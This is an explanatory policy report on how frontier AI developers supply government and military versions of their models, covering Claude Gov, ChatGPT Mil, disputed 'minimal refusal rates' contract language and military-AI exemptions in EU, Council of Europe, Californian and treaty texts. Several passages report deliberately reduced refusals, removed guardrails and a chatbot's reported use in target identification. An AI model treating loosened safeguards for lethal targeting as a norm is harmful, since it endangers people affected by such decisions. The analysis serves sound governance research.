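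The Pentagon could also give the companies test datasets built around military tasks, its plans for adopting AI, and briefings on missions and threats. One stated purpose of the briefings was to "inform development / release of technologies".

All four agreements also provide for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for challenges in areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. A company could refine only the government version and the software around it, or it could use what it learned from the military to train its next base model for all customers. In the second case, military requirements would influence the training of a model that civilians also use. The published passages neither require nor rule out this second approach.

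OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026, for classified networks, goes further on staffing by providing for company engineers to work within the military and help personnel set up and use the system. They may go to "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands that run operations. There, they could see more of how the military uses a model than a supplier that only delivers software. But the clause covers technical help, and The Intercept mentions no duty to monitor or report misuse.

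The Pentagon redacted some of the most useful parts of the released papers. As the projects grew, it added new items to the list of what it was buying, then blacked out their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. It removed the full text of the "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February amendment, and of the section on "Mission Models", which are versions for national security work. The released papers for Google and xAI have no oversight section, but those companies may still have oversight terms, because the government had not yet released their agreements for classified networks.

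The released contract clauses may not all have taken effect. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) recounts how a government lawyer confirmed that one OpenAI document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation and later called it a non-final version. The Intercept had asked only for signed contracts, and none of the pages were marked as drafts.

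Experts disagree with the companies about what the papers mean. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that the companies' engineers were working "in lockstep" with the military on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The published passages mention warfighting, intelligence and autonomous systems, so her reading is possible, but they don't describe a targeting product. Heidy Khlaaf, who criticized OpenAI's 2024 policy change, sees a conflict of interest in the deal's requirement that the companies forecast the risks of their own future models for the Pentagon. OpenAI said its signed agreement contains the limits it had announced publicly.

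### Purchases by other governments

In January 2026 France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, a Paris company that develops large language models. The agreement gives the armed services and several public bodies attached to the ministry access to Mistral's models and software on infrastructure under French control. Mistral also sells to businesses and publishes the weights of many of its models, so the French military and private users abroad may be able to run the same model.

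Israel's military obtained OpenAI's commercial models through Microsoft's Azure cloud, and OpenAI said it had no partnership with the Israeli military. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the military's use of AI services from Microsoft and OpenAI had risen by March 2024 to almost 200 times its level before the attack of 7 October 2023. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defense ministry after reports that the unit stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at its customer's data. A military can thus become a heavy user of a frontier model without any contract with its developer, and the cloud company, rather than the developer, may hold the evidence of that use.

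Some arrangements abroad may not involve armed forces. OpenAI lists cyber defense partnerships with Japan, South Korea, Germany and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU agency is a civilian body.

### How much of the supply is shared

The public record strongly suggests that the American military buys mainly from the same product lines as civilians. OpenAI offered the government its commercial models, with custom ones for national security only "on a limited basis", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security*. The contract was worth up to $200 million, about a week of OpenAI's revenue at its June 2025 rate of $10 billion a year. That is too little to pay for a separate frontier model,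 though it could pay for a good deal of adaptation.

There are signs that companies sometimes supply government customers first. Reflection had an agreement for classified networks before it had a public model. Breaking Defense also noted reports that the National Security Agency, which belongs to the Defense Department, was using Anthropic's Mythos before its public release. A definition of shared supply that covered only models already on sale to the public would not have covered either case at the time of the military purchase.

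Some government versions of these models serve civilian agencies. On 27 October 2026 Anthropic announced a 40% discount on Claude, including Claude for Government, for federal, state and local agencies. It says about 500 such organisations use its models, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. A treaty that treated all government sales as military would exempt models used by Utah's state agencies, which ran one of the pilots Anthropic cites.

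The public announcements don't show whether the military's copies have the same weights as the public versions, how many custom models exist, or how much computation went into them. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, complains that the public lacks even basic information about the kinds of AI systems the Pentagon is adopting.

*DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI*, published by MeriTalk, describes guidance under which Pentagon buyers can ask vendors about a model's training, evaluation and safeguards, depending on the system's risk. The department wrote these rules to enforce President Trump's order against ideological bias in AI, and officials can adjust how much documentation they demand. Any records they collected would still cover much of what a treaty inspector would want to know, but they would belong to the military customer whose models the inspector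 was trying to classify.

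## How does a government version differ from the commercial model?

Developers sell government versions under separate names, such as Claude Gov and ChatGPT Mil, but the name alone isn't enough to tell how much the model differs from the commercial one. A developer can run the same weights on a separate server, change the safeguards around them, or alter the weights with further post-training. It can also pretrain a new model for the government alone, which is the only way to give the military a base model that civilians don't share.

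| How the government version differs | What it shares with the commercial model | Known cases |
|---|---|---|
| Separate server | All the weights | Probably ChatGPT Gov and the OpenAI model at Los Alamos |
| Different safeguards | All the weights | Probably ChatGPT Mil, though its weights may differ too |
| Further post-training | The base model | Claude Gov |
| Separate pretraining | At most some data and methods | None known |

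Claude Gov combines several of these differences. It has different weights and runs on separate servers under looser usage rules.

### Claude Gov

The clearest evidence that a government version has altered weights is Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its California case against the Pentagon. The complaint mentions a "custom fine-tuned version of Claude" for classified networks. This is almost certainly Claude Gov, which the complaint also describes as tailored to national security work. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so Claude Gov is more than the commercial model on a secure server.

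Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, lists four differences. The first is that Claude Gov refuses less often when it handles classified material. A commercial model has good reason to be cautious with such material, since it can't tell a cleared analyst from a member of the public with a leaked document. The other three differences are improvements in ability. Claude Gov understands intelligence and defense documents better, is more proficient in languages and dialects that matter to national security, and is better at interpreting complex cybersecurity data.

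According to the complaint, Claude Gov is also less likely to refuse requests about military operations and threat analysis. Anthropic had reason to stress its flexibility because it was responding to the charge of obstructing the military. But it had already announced in June 2025, before the dispute began, that the model refused less often when working with classified material.

Refusals are separate from contract terms, so a fine-tuned model might carry out a request that the contract forbids or refuse one that the contract allows.

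Claude Gov can run in top secret environments, according to a person familiar with the product cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025). Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic got Claude onto classified networks through a 2024 deal with Palantir and Amazon Web Services, which operated the software platforms and cloud services that hosted it.

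Claude had few tools in the classified environment. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon adviser, likened it to a chatbot rather than an agent that acts freely. It ran on top of existing software in tightly controlled parts of that environment and had no connection to weapons. A chatbot can still help to select a target if a person acts on its answer, and The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Claude for "target identification" in Iran, according to The Intercept.

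According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't see how the Pentagon uses Claude, and it told the D.C. appeals court that it has no "kill switch" and that the Pentagon can test models before deployment. This suggests that updates arrive as new versions, which the department can examine before installing them. The product announcement doesn't include an update schedule, the name of the commercial model behind Claude Gov, or the amount of computation spent on fine-tuning. It also offers no test results to support the claim that Claude Gov underwent "the same rigorous safety testing" as other Claude models.

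### OpenAI's government versions

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Gov in January 2025 for government agencies in general. It offered GPT-4o, then the company's flagship commercial model, and agencies could run it in their own Microsoft Azure cloud. The announcement described hosting and features such as file uploads and custom assistants, but did not mention special training. ChatGPT Gov therefore appears to use the same model as the commercial version, hosted on different servers.

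The same month, OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Los Alamos designs nuclear weapons, and its scientists were to share the model with scientists from two other national laboratories. The installation would put a copy of the model's weights outside OpenAI's own servers. The announced terms did not specify whether OpenAI would change what the model refuses to do for weapons scientists or how often it would replace the model.

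ChatGPT Mil, the version on GenAI.mil, runs at Impact Level 5. OpenAI says that data processed on the platform stays inside the government environment and does not train its public or commercial models (Military Times, *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*, 2026). This promise covers the data, so it would not stop OpenAI's engineers from applying general lessons from military customers to the next commercial model.

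In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to remove many of its usual user restrictions for GenAI.mil, although some guardrails remained, according to a Reuters report in iTnews, *Pentagon pushing AI companies to expand on classified networks*. The report doesn't specify which restrictions OpenAI removed, or whether they were written rules, filters or refusals that came from training. Vincent calls the models on GenAI.mil "government-tuned" without explaining the term, which could mean fine-tuning or only an adapted interface.

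OpenAI has been more specific about its agreement for classified networks. It says that its cloud-only setup keeps the models off "edge devices", meaning hardware in the field such as drones. Its safeguards include classifiers, smaller programs that check requests and answers for prohibited uses. The company says it does not supply "guardrails off" or "non-safety trained" models, but that statement would still allow further post-training that makes a model refuse less often on particular subjects.

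OpenAI also claims that other developers have "reduced or removed" their guardrails for national security work and rely mainly on usage policies. OpenAI names no company, and it was defending its own contract when it made the claim. Anthropic's description of Claude Gov supports the claim that a competitor reduced refusals, but not the claim that it removed its safeguards.

OpenAI says its setup lets it "independently verify" that the Pentagon respects its limits, while Anthropic says it cannot observe this. Hosting may explain the difference, since Claude reached classified networks through Palantir and Amazon. OpenAI's claim is hard to check because the Pentagon blacked out the oversight section of the released contract.

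### Gemini for Government and Grok for Government

Much less is public about the other two products on GenAI.mil, Gemini for Government and Grok for Government. Vincent reports that both are approved for Impact Level 5. Google and xAI had made deals similar to OpenAI's on user restrictions before February 2026, according to iTnews, so both versions probably operate under looser rules than the commercial ones.

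Descriptions of what the products do give little detail. A defense official recommended Gemini for search and ChatGPT for work with text, according to Military Times. According to TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models for 'warfighter needs'*, the Pentagon promised "immediate productivity gains" from Grok for Government. Neither description indicates whether Google or xAI fine-tuned the weights, which requests the models refuse, or how often the companies update them. The word "tailored" in TechRadar's headline is as ambiguous as Vincent's "tuned".

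It isn't clear from press accounts which security levels GenAI.mil works at. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, cites a report that the platform already hosts several companies' technology at levels 6 and 7, but also quotes Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, as saying that officials were "looking at" taking GenAI.mil to higher classification levels. Almost two months later, Military Times still described it as a level 5 platform for unclassified work.

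### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

The Pentagon asked OpenAI for special models that would rarely refuse requests. Version P00003 of their 2025 agreement, which The Intercept obtained, requires OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates".

Whether OpenAI accepted this wording is disputed. A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed to P00003. A government lawyer first confirmed the version with the clause as the signed contract and later called it non-final. The lawyer withdrew the confirmation within hours, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, and later promised the correct version without giving a date.

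OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the company "has never agreed" to such language. He said the released paper appeared to be an earlier Pentagon draft, and that the department removed the clause after OpenAI rejected it. Pentagon official Trevor Tiedeman suggested there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" in the release of records. He promised a full explanation and then stopped answering questions.

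OpenAI's account is plausible, since a signature on P00003 doesn't prove which draft the parties signed. But neither side gave The Intercept the text that they say replaced it. The Pentagon's denial covers only the phrase "minimal refusal rates" in active contracts. The February agreement for classified networks also has a section headed "Mission Models," but it is blacked out. The Pentagon clearly wanted such models, and the term remained in use after the disputed version, but its current definition is secret.

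The clause would be vague even if it were binding, because a refusal rate depends on what people ask and the clause specifies neither test questions nor a number. Suppose a model declines 1 in 100 questions about logistics and 60 in 100 about targeting. Its refusal rate would look low to a supply office and high to a targeting team. OpenAI could lower either figure with further post-training, new instructions to the model, or a change to its filters, and only post-training would alter the weights.

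Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, thinks the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards". The gap between military and public use is wide: the consumer version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise airstrike targets. But a developer can train a model to answer such questions and still make it refuse to help with, for example, biological weapons. The clause doesn't require those other refusals, so Khlaaf's reading is possible, but it isn't the only one.

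### Why government tools lag behind commercial ones

A government version can be less useful than the commercial model even when both have the same weights. One official needed four hours on government systems for a task that took 20 minutes at home, because the government version lacked features of the system around the model, which a better model alone would not supply.

Security approval adds delay. Before a frontier model can join GenAI.mil, it must go through testing that involves the National Security Agency and the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the military's communications infrastructure, according to a former defense official cited by Military Times. The Pentagon must also issue an "authority to operate", a formal approval for software on its networks. Stanley's department is trying out AI agents for part of this work. He told Edwards' sources that people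 now "type out massive pages of documents every time". OpenAI released ChatGPT Mil with only the core features and plans to add others over time.

Some restrictions come from the military itself. Navy guidance prohibits personal and health information on GenAI.mil, although the Navy told its commands to move to the platform by 30 April.

The department gave Congress a more favourable example in May. It said nine writers in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used GenAI.mil to produce a complete set of orders for an exercise in six weeks, when a much larger staff would normally need six to nine months. The example is the department's own, but it doesn't contradict the official's account of the four-hour tasks. Chatbots are well suited to writing long documents, but work that moves between several programs depends on connections that GenAI.mil didn't have.

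Delay also complicates any claim that two versions share the same weights. If approval takes months, the public may already have a newer model when the government version arrives, so the government version might match an older commercial model but not the current one. Military Times identifies the product on GenAI.mil as ChatGPT but doesn't name the GPT model inside it.

### Training on classified data

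Until now, frontier models have processed classified documents but have not been trained on them. When an analyst gives a model a surveillance report, the text affects the answer but does not change the model's weights. Training on the report would change the weights, so the model could use the report's contents later without being given the report again.

The Pentagon is discussing letting AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Companies such as OpenAI or xAI would train a copy of a model in accredited data centres. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company employees would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. The department would begin with unclassified material such as commercial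 satellite images. The only source is an anonymous defense official, who described a plan, not a completed training run.

Such training would add specialised knowledge to the base model's general abilities, for example how intelligence reports are written or what particular equipment looks like from above. It would also create a security problem, because language models can reproduce parts of their training data, and a user cleared for one subject might extract secrets about another. The military would have to protect the model's weights as carefully as the documents it was trained on.

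The developer could not safely copy those changes into its commercial model. It would also have to repeat the training for every new base model, which would make it hard to meet the Pentagon's target of deploying new models within 30 days. The military and civilian versions would diverge after each release, then start again from the next shared base model.

This kind of training might need very little computation. Suppose model M, from the invented example, has 2 trillion parameters, and company C trains it once on 10 billion tokens of classified text. The European Commission's formula gives 6 × (2 × 10^12) × 10^10, or 1.2 × 10^23 operations, which is about 0.012% of the 10^27 operations used to train M. C's 100,000 chips could do it in about 40 minutes, and 1,000 chips could do it in less than three days. A small classified data centre could therefore significantly change a model that it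 could not have pretrained.

### How much computation post-training takes

The 1% of computation that C uses for the government version of M matches the typical share that Heim and Koessler reported in 2024, but developers now use more for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported about 2.8 million chip-hours for its V3 model and 147,000, or about 5% as many, for the training that turned it into a reasoning model, R1. A chart at xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 showed roughly as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Chip-hours and launch charts are rougher evidence than a count of operations, and the leading American developers rarely publish either.

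The table applies these shares to M, under the example treaty's limit of 10^26 operations.

| Post-training as a share of pretraining | Basis | Operations for M | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012% | One pass over 10 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10^23 | About 1/800 |
| 1% | Typical share in 2024 | 10^25 | One tenth |
| 5% | DeepSeek's R1 | 5 × 10^25 | Half |
| 14% | Largest share in Heim and Koessler, apart from a small robotics model | 1.4 × 10^26 | 1.4 times |
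| 100% | xAI's Grok 4 | 10^27 | 10 times |

M's post-training would cross the limit by itself only if it used more than a tenth as much computation as pretraining. The larger shares in the table are for post-training that improves a model for every customer, so they are a poor guide to what a company does for the government alone. An extra round that lowers refusals or teaches a model to read intelligence reports would probably fall near the top of the table. Anthropic is the only one of these developers to have publicly confirmed such a round, and it has not disclosed the round's size.

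## How do current laws and proposed treaties treat military AI?

How much a company changes a model for the military matters legally only if some rule applies to models. Most existing exemptions for military AI apply to things such as finished products, purposes or kinds of government activity, not to models. Their drafters were regulating products and protecting rights, not limiting training. Limits on training exist only as proposals, which differ on whether they would bind armed forces.

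### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the most developed law on general-purpose AI. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems "where and in so far" they are marketed, deployed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The phrase "in so far" makes the exemption partial, so an army's use of a system can be exempt while a police force's use of the same system is not. The exemption applies "with or without modification", so it covers both specially adapted and off-the-shelf systems, and "regardless of the type of entity", so it covers private contractors as well as defense ministries.

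Recital 24 of the EU AI Act covers AI systems with both military and civilian uses. Recitals are the explanatory preamble to an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they don't create duties by themselves. If a company markets a system for both military and civilian purposes, it must make sure the system complies with the Act. If an army uses a civilian system for defense, that use is exempt, whether or not the system is modified. If someone uses a military system for civilian, humanitarian or police work, even temporarily, the Act applies and the new user must make sure the system complies.

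The recital gives two reasons for the exemption. The EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states, and the drafters considered public international law a better framework for lethal force and other military activity. Neither reason depends on how the system was made or how dangerous it is.

Critics think the boundary is too loose. *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) quotes Justinas Lingevičius, a political scientist at Vilnius University, who said that the exemption leaves military AI "largely outside regulation" and that the law does not explicitly address dual-use systems. The second point is only partly right, since recital 24 does address systems sold for both purposes, though recitals are not binding. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify answered that defense systems already face procurement and certification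 standards that are "de facto mandatory". However, the military customer controls those standards and can change them.

Another difficulty is that the AI Act exempts national security but covers public security, and the same agency may use one system to track a foreign spy and to investigate an ordinary crime. A post on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, warns that the distinction is hard to draw in practice and that a future court ruling could narrow the exemption.

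### Systems and models in the AI Act

The AI Act's military exemption covers AI "systems", meaning working products such as ChatGPT. The Act regulates the general-purpose models inside them separately. The law firm CMS explains in *General-purpose AI models* that different companies can hold the duties on models and the duties on systems, and that both sets may apply at once.

The military exemption in Article 2 of the EU AI Act mentions only AI systems, while the exemptions for scientific research and for research and testing before a product reaches the market cover "AI systems or AI models". A lawyer could argue from this difference that the drafters did not mean to exempt models from the Act when they are used for military purposes. On that reading, a developer that sells a model in the EU would keep its duties as a model provider even if armies also use the model.

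The textual argument is strongest for a model that a company also sells to the public, and weakest for one that it makes for a single government. The military paragraph opens with a broader sentence that preserves the member states' powers over national security, whatever "type of entity" they entrust with the work. Although that sentence does not mention models, it could take a model outside the law if a government commissioned the model solely for its own security services.

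The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, and EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, lists the original as in force alongside the new regulation. The amendment changed other paragraphs of Article 2 but not the one on military use, so the mismatch between systems and models remains.

The AI Act's military exemption is also an awkward model for a treaty on training because of when the law applies. Article 2 leaves out research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, so the law mostly applies at release. A limit on training would have to apply when training starts, before there is a system for anyone to use exclusively for defense.

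The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for connected products, uses a different test. It exempts products "developed or modified exclusively for national security or defence purposes" and products "specifically designed to process classified information" (European Union, 2024). This exemption depends on how a product was developed, so a version that a company altered only for the military could qualify, while the commercial original would not. The AI Act's exemption depends on how people market and use a system, regardless of whether it was altered.

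### The Council of Europe's convention

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes the Council of Europe's AI convention as the only binding international treaty on AI. The Council, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the convention for signature in Vilnius (Council of Europe, 2024). The convention is meant to keep activities throughout the life of an AI system consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 3 sets separate rules for national security and national defense.

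Under the Council of Europe's AI convention, a state "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to activities that protect its national security interests, though it may choose to. This exemption is conditional on the "understanding" that the activities respect international law, including human rights law, and democratic institutions. The convention excludes defense without giving states a choice or setting conditions: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." The European Commission (2025) traces the defense exclusion to the Council of Europe's statute, so the negotiators did not devise it specifically for AI.

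The difference matters for organisations that do both kinds of work, such as the US National Security Agency, which gathers intelligence but belongs to the Defense Department. A government could describe such an agency's work as defense and avoid even the condition about human rights.

The convention's exemptions for national security and defense both depend on what an activity relates to, and neither requires an exclusively military purpose. The defense rule is especially wide because "matters relating to" defense could include a company's work on a model for the army as well as the army's use of it. The convention has no counterpart to the EU's rule that a system with mixed purposes stays covered. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises the national security rule as a "blanket exemption" that applies whatever type of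 organisation does the work. That phrase fits the defense rule better, because the national security rule carries a condition, although the condition may do little to constrain a state that judges its own compliance.

Another paragraph of the convention excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. During most of the period that a training treaty would regulate, the convention therefore imposes little on civilian developers either.

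Schwab and colleagues looked for rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own, including the EU, Britain, India and Brazil. The eight that had negotiated or signed the convention took on no duties specific to general-purpose AI by doing so. Only 22% of the provisions found were in binding law. Prohibitions on uses of a system were nearly four times as common as prohibitions on its capabilities. Most countries have hardly any rules on models, so they have not had to decide whether to exempt military models from them.

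Schwab and colleagues say they left defense out of their survey because defense exemptions like the EU's recur across those jurisdictions. They add that governments often regulate military AI through unpublished documents, so outsiders can't tell whether a rule is secret or doesn't exist.

### California's law on frontier developers

American states have begun to regulate the developers themselves. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its duties concern "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents". Schwab and colleagues note that EU law has no exact equivalent of either term.

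The law's exemption for the federal government is in its definition of catastrophic risk, which excludes risk from the government's lawful activity. This does not exempt any model or company from the law, so a developer whose largest customer was the Pentagon would still have to meet the requirements for its frontier models. But when assessing catastrophic risk, the developer could leave out whatever the Pentagon lawfully did with those models.

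The exclusion works much like the all-lawful-purposes clause in defense contracts. A developer that has accepted the clause does not have to count the risks from uses it can no longer refuse. The remaining check is the federal law that determines which uses are lawful.

California's drafters had less freedom than treaty negotiators would have, because federal law overrides state law and a U.S. state can't regulate how the armed forces fight. Countries could choose to bind their own militaries in a treaty.

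### Treaty proposals

Some proposals exclude military AI. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager and colleagues (2023) suggest an international organisation that would certify countries, not companies, for their oversight of civilian AI. Other countries could then refuse goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified places. Enforcement through trade suits commercial products well but would have little effect on a system that an army builds for itself and never exports. A certified country would also have to decide whether a model counts as civilian when companies and soldiers both use it.

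By contrast, the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published in November 2025, contains no military exemption in its article on training. Each country promises not to carry out training runs above the draft's limits, and not to let any company or other organisation under its authority do so. The first promise covers the government itself, including its defense ministry, and the second covers its companies. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the draft as one example of what an agreement might look like.

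The proposed treaty would heavily restrict and monitor military AI work. It would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations and post-training runs above 10^23. Other runs above 10^22 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors present at the training site. The international technical body would also get supervised access to all the code and data.

A single pass over 10 billion tokens of classified text would take 1.2 × 10^23 operations for model M, as calculated earlier. That is far fewer operations than the original training took, but it would exceed the draft's limit on post-training. A run on a tenth as much text would be legal only with the approval of both countries' inspectors. The commentary on the article lists classified data among the material that inspectors must not disclose, so Scher and colleagues evidently expected some inspected runs to involve government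 secrets.

A government could ask the technical body to exempt defense work, but the United States and China would each have a veto. An exemption for either country's military would therefore last only as long as the other country tolerated it.

The draft restricts the development of AI much more than its use. Scher and colleagues want people to keep the benefits of existing models, and they focus on preventing new training because controlling use would require more intrusive measures. Under their training article, an army could keep running models that already existed. The EU takes the opposite approach, exempting military uses and leaving development before release mostly alone.

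They cover everyone because of the danger they are meant to prevent. The draft's preamble warns that superintelligence "would lead to the deaths of all people", and the danger would be the same whether a ministry or a company had built it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, opens with the same warning. A negotiator who feared terrorists with AI-designed weapons more than AI itself might accept an exemption for disciplined armed forces, but one who shares the premise of these drafts could not.

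Scher and colleagues acknowledge that powerful states, such as the permanent members of the UN Security Council, will join an agreement only if it serves their national security. They argue that leaders who understood the danger would see a halt as serving it. Nothing in either government's conduct in 2026 suggests that its leaders have reached that view.

A treaty can also make no mention of the military. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes a worldwide moratorium on "dangerous AI development", with principles taken partly from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its stated aim distinguishes AI by how dangerous it is, not by who buys it. A treaty with no clause on the military is ordinarily presumed to cover it, because treaties bind the whole state, including its armed forces. Governments that want an exemption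 therefore have to write one into the text. Domestic law is different because regulators may have no power over the army even when the statute does not mention it.

### What the United States and China have agreed

Any limit on frontier training would need both the United States and China, and they have agreed to talk. After Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. The next exchange is due by November. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the title does not commit the two sides to discussing the hypothetical systems MIRI wants to prevent.

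*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that American officials had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, so military matters could well come up in the talks. But the White House fact sheet does not define an incident, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, wrote that the talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The announced terms do not limit either country's training and set no rule that would need an exemption.

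By one account, Trump and Xi went further on military use when they met in China in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they agreed to keep people involved in every military decision that relies on AI. According to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, no written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement, so its exact wording is unknown, as is whether Chinese officials would describe it the same way.

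Much would depend on what counts as involvement. A commander who approves a machine's recommendation within seconds is involved in the decision, but may not have evaluated the recommendation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine. The understanding is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's arguments. Earlier in the year, its technology chief, Emil Michael, defended a laser that would shoot down drones by itself while soldiers slept.

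The understanding covers use but not development, so both countries could honor it and still train models of any size for any customer.

### The texts compared

None of these texts exempts a particular model or developer. The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest, because its exemption depends on how a product was developed or modified. The exemptions in the other laws depend on a use or activity, and all of them predate any agreed limit on training.

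| Text | What is exempt | Object of the exemption | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | AI systems marketed, deployed or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes | System, judged by its use | In force |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Products developed or modified exclusively for defense or national security | System, judged by its development | Adopted in 2024 |
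| Council of Europe convention, Article 3(2) | Activities that protect national security, if they respect international law | Use and other activities, at each state's choice | Binding on states that ratify it |
| Council of Europe convention, Article 3(4) | All matters relating to national defense | Use and other activities | Binding on states that ratify it |
| California's SB 53 | Risk from lawful federal activity | Use by the federal government | State law |
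| Trager and colleagues | AI that is not civilian | A whole sector | Proposal |
| Scher and colleagues, article on training | No military exemption | None | Proposal |
| Trump–Xi understanding | Nothing; it restricts military use | None | Unwritten |

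## Is a government version civilian or military in a treaty's terms?

The laws in force exempt uses, products and activities, so they don't settle whether a government version of a commercial model is civilian or military. A treaty would need its own test. Existing law suggests five, based on the version's purpose, its design, whether it was built from a civilian base model, how much further training it received, and how closely its abilities match the commercial model's. These tests give conflicting answers for the same version. Officials wrote the underlying rules mainly for product safety and exports.

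### Exclusive military purpose

Under this test, a version is military if its supplier markets it, and its customers use it, only for military, defense or national security work. The wording comes from Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, which exempts a system only for its military uses. A treaty that had to give the whole version a single status couldn't separate military uses from others. Once one police force became a customer, either the army would lose its exemption or the police would share it.

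The AI Act's exemption for scientific research is stricter. It covers systems and models "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose" of research, as *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) explains. A military equivalent would require the version to have a solely military purpose both when the developer builds it and when the customer starts using it. Company C, the developer in the invented example, post-trained its government version only for the military but pretrained the base model for all its customers, so the treaty would have to specify which stage counts as development.

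An inspector couldn't tell whether a government version is civilian or military by examining the model. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, point out that developers don't train general-purpose models for any particular job. A language model learns to fill in missing words, and it gains a wide range of abilities as a result. A hiring tool's training data shows its purpose, but base model M's data wouldn't show a military or civilian purpose. The evidence would have to come from contracts and customer lists.

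Wang and colleagues conclude that regulators should target applications and their effects instead of models. That makes sense for hiring or lending, where the harm occurs in the application, but it doesn't help with a limit on training.

### Special design for military use

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. Some entries on its control list cover items "specially designed" for a certain function. The bureau's *Definitions of Terms* defines that phrase in two steps, which officials call "catch" and "release".

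The rules cover an item if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function described in a list entry. A broader test also covers parts, components, accessories, attachments and software that are for use in or with something on the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Specially Designed" Decision Tool* takes exporters through these criteria one at a time.

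The rules then release some of the parts and software they initially cover. They release software that has the same function and performance as software already in production for uncontrolled products. They also release software developed for both controlled and uncontrolled products, or for general use with no particular product in mind. A company that relies on either of the last two grounds needs documents from the time of development, such as design papers, marketing plans or contracts.

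These releases don't apply to finished products. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains that a finished product is specially designed if, and only if, it meets the "peculiarly responsible" criterion.

A lot would therefore depend on whether officials treated a model as software or as a finished product. If they treated it as software, M might count as military when an army ran it inside a listed command system, but C built M for general use and could prove it. A government version with M's exact weights on a separate server would also count as civilian, because it performs the same function equally well. A version that C had fine-tuned for threat analysis would probably count as military, because C made it for a defense customer and the contract would be evidence against any claim of general use.

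If officials treated the fine-tuned version as a finished product, C would have a better argument. Suppose the treaty's list included models that help select military targets. C could say that the relevant ability came from pretraining, which M shares, and that the extra training only made the model refuse less often. An inspector could reply that a model that always refuses does not perform the function. The wording of the US rules doesn't settle who would be right.

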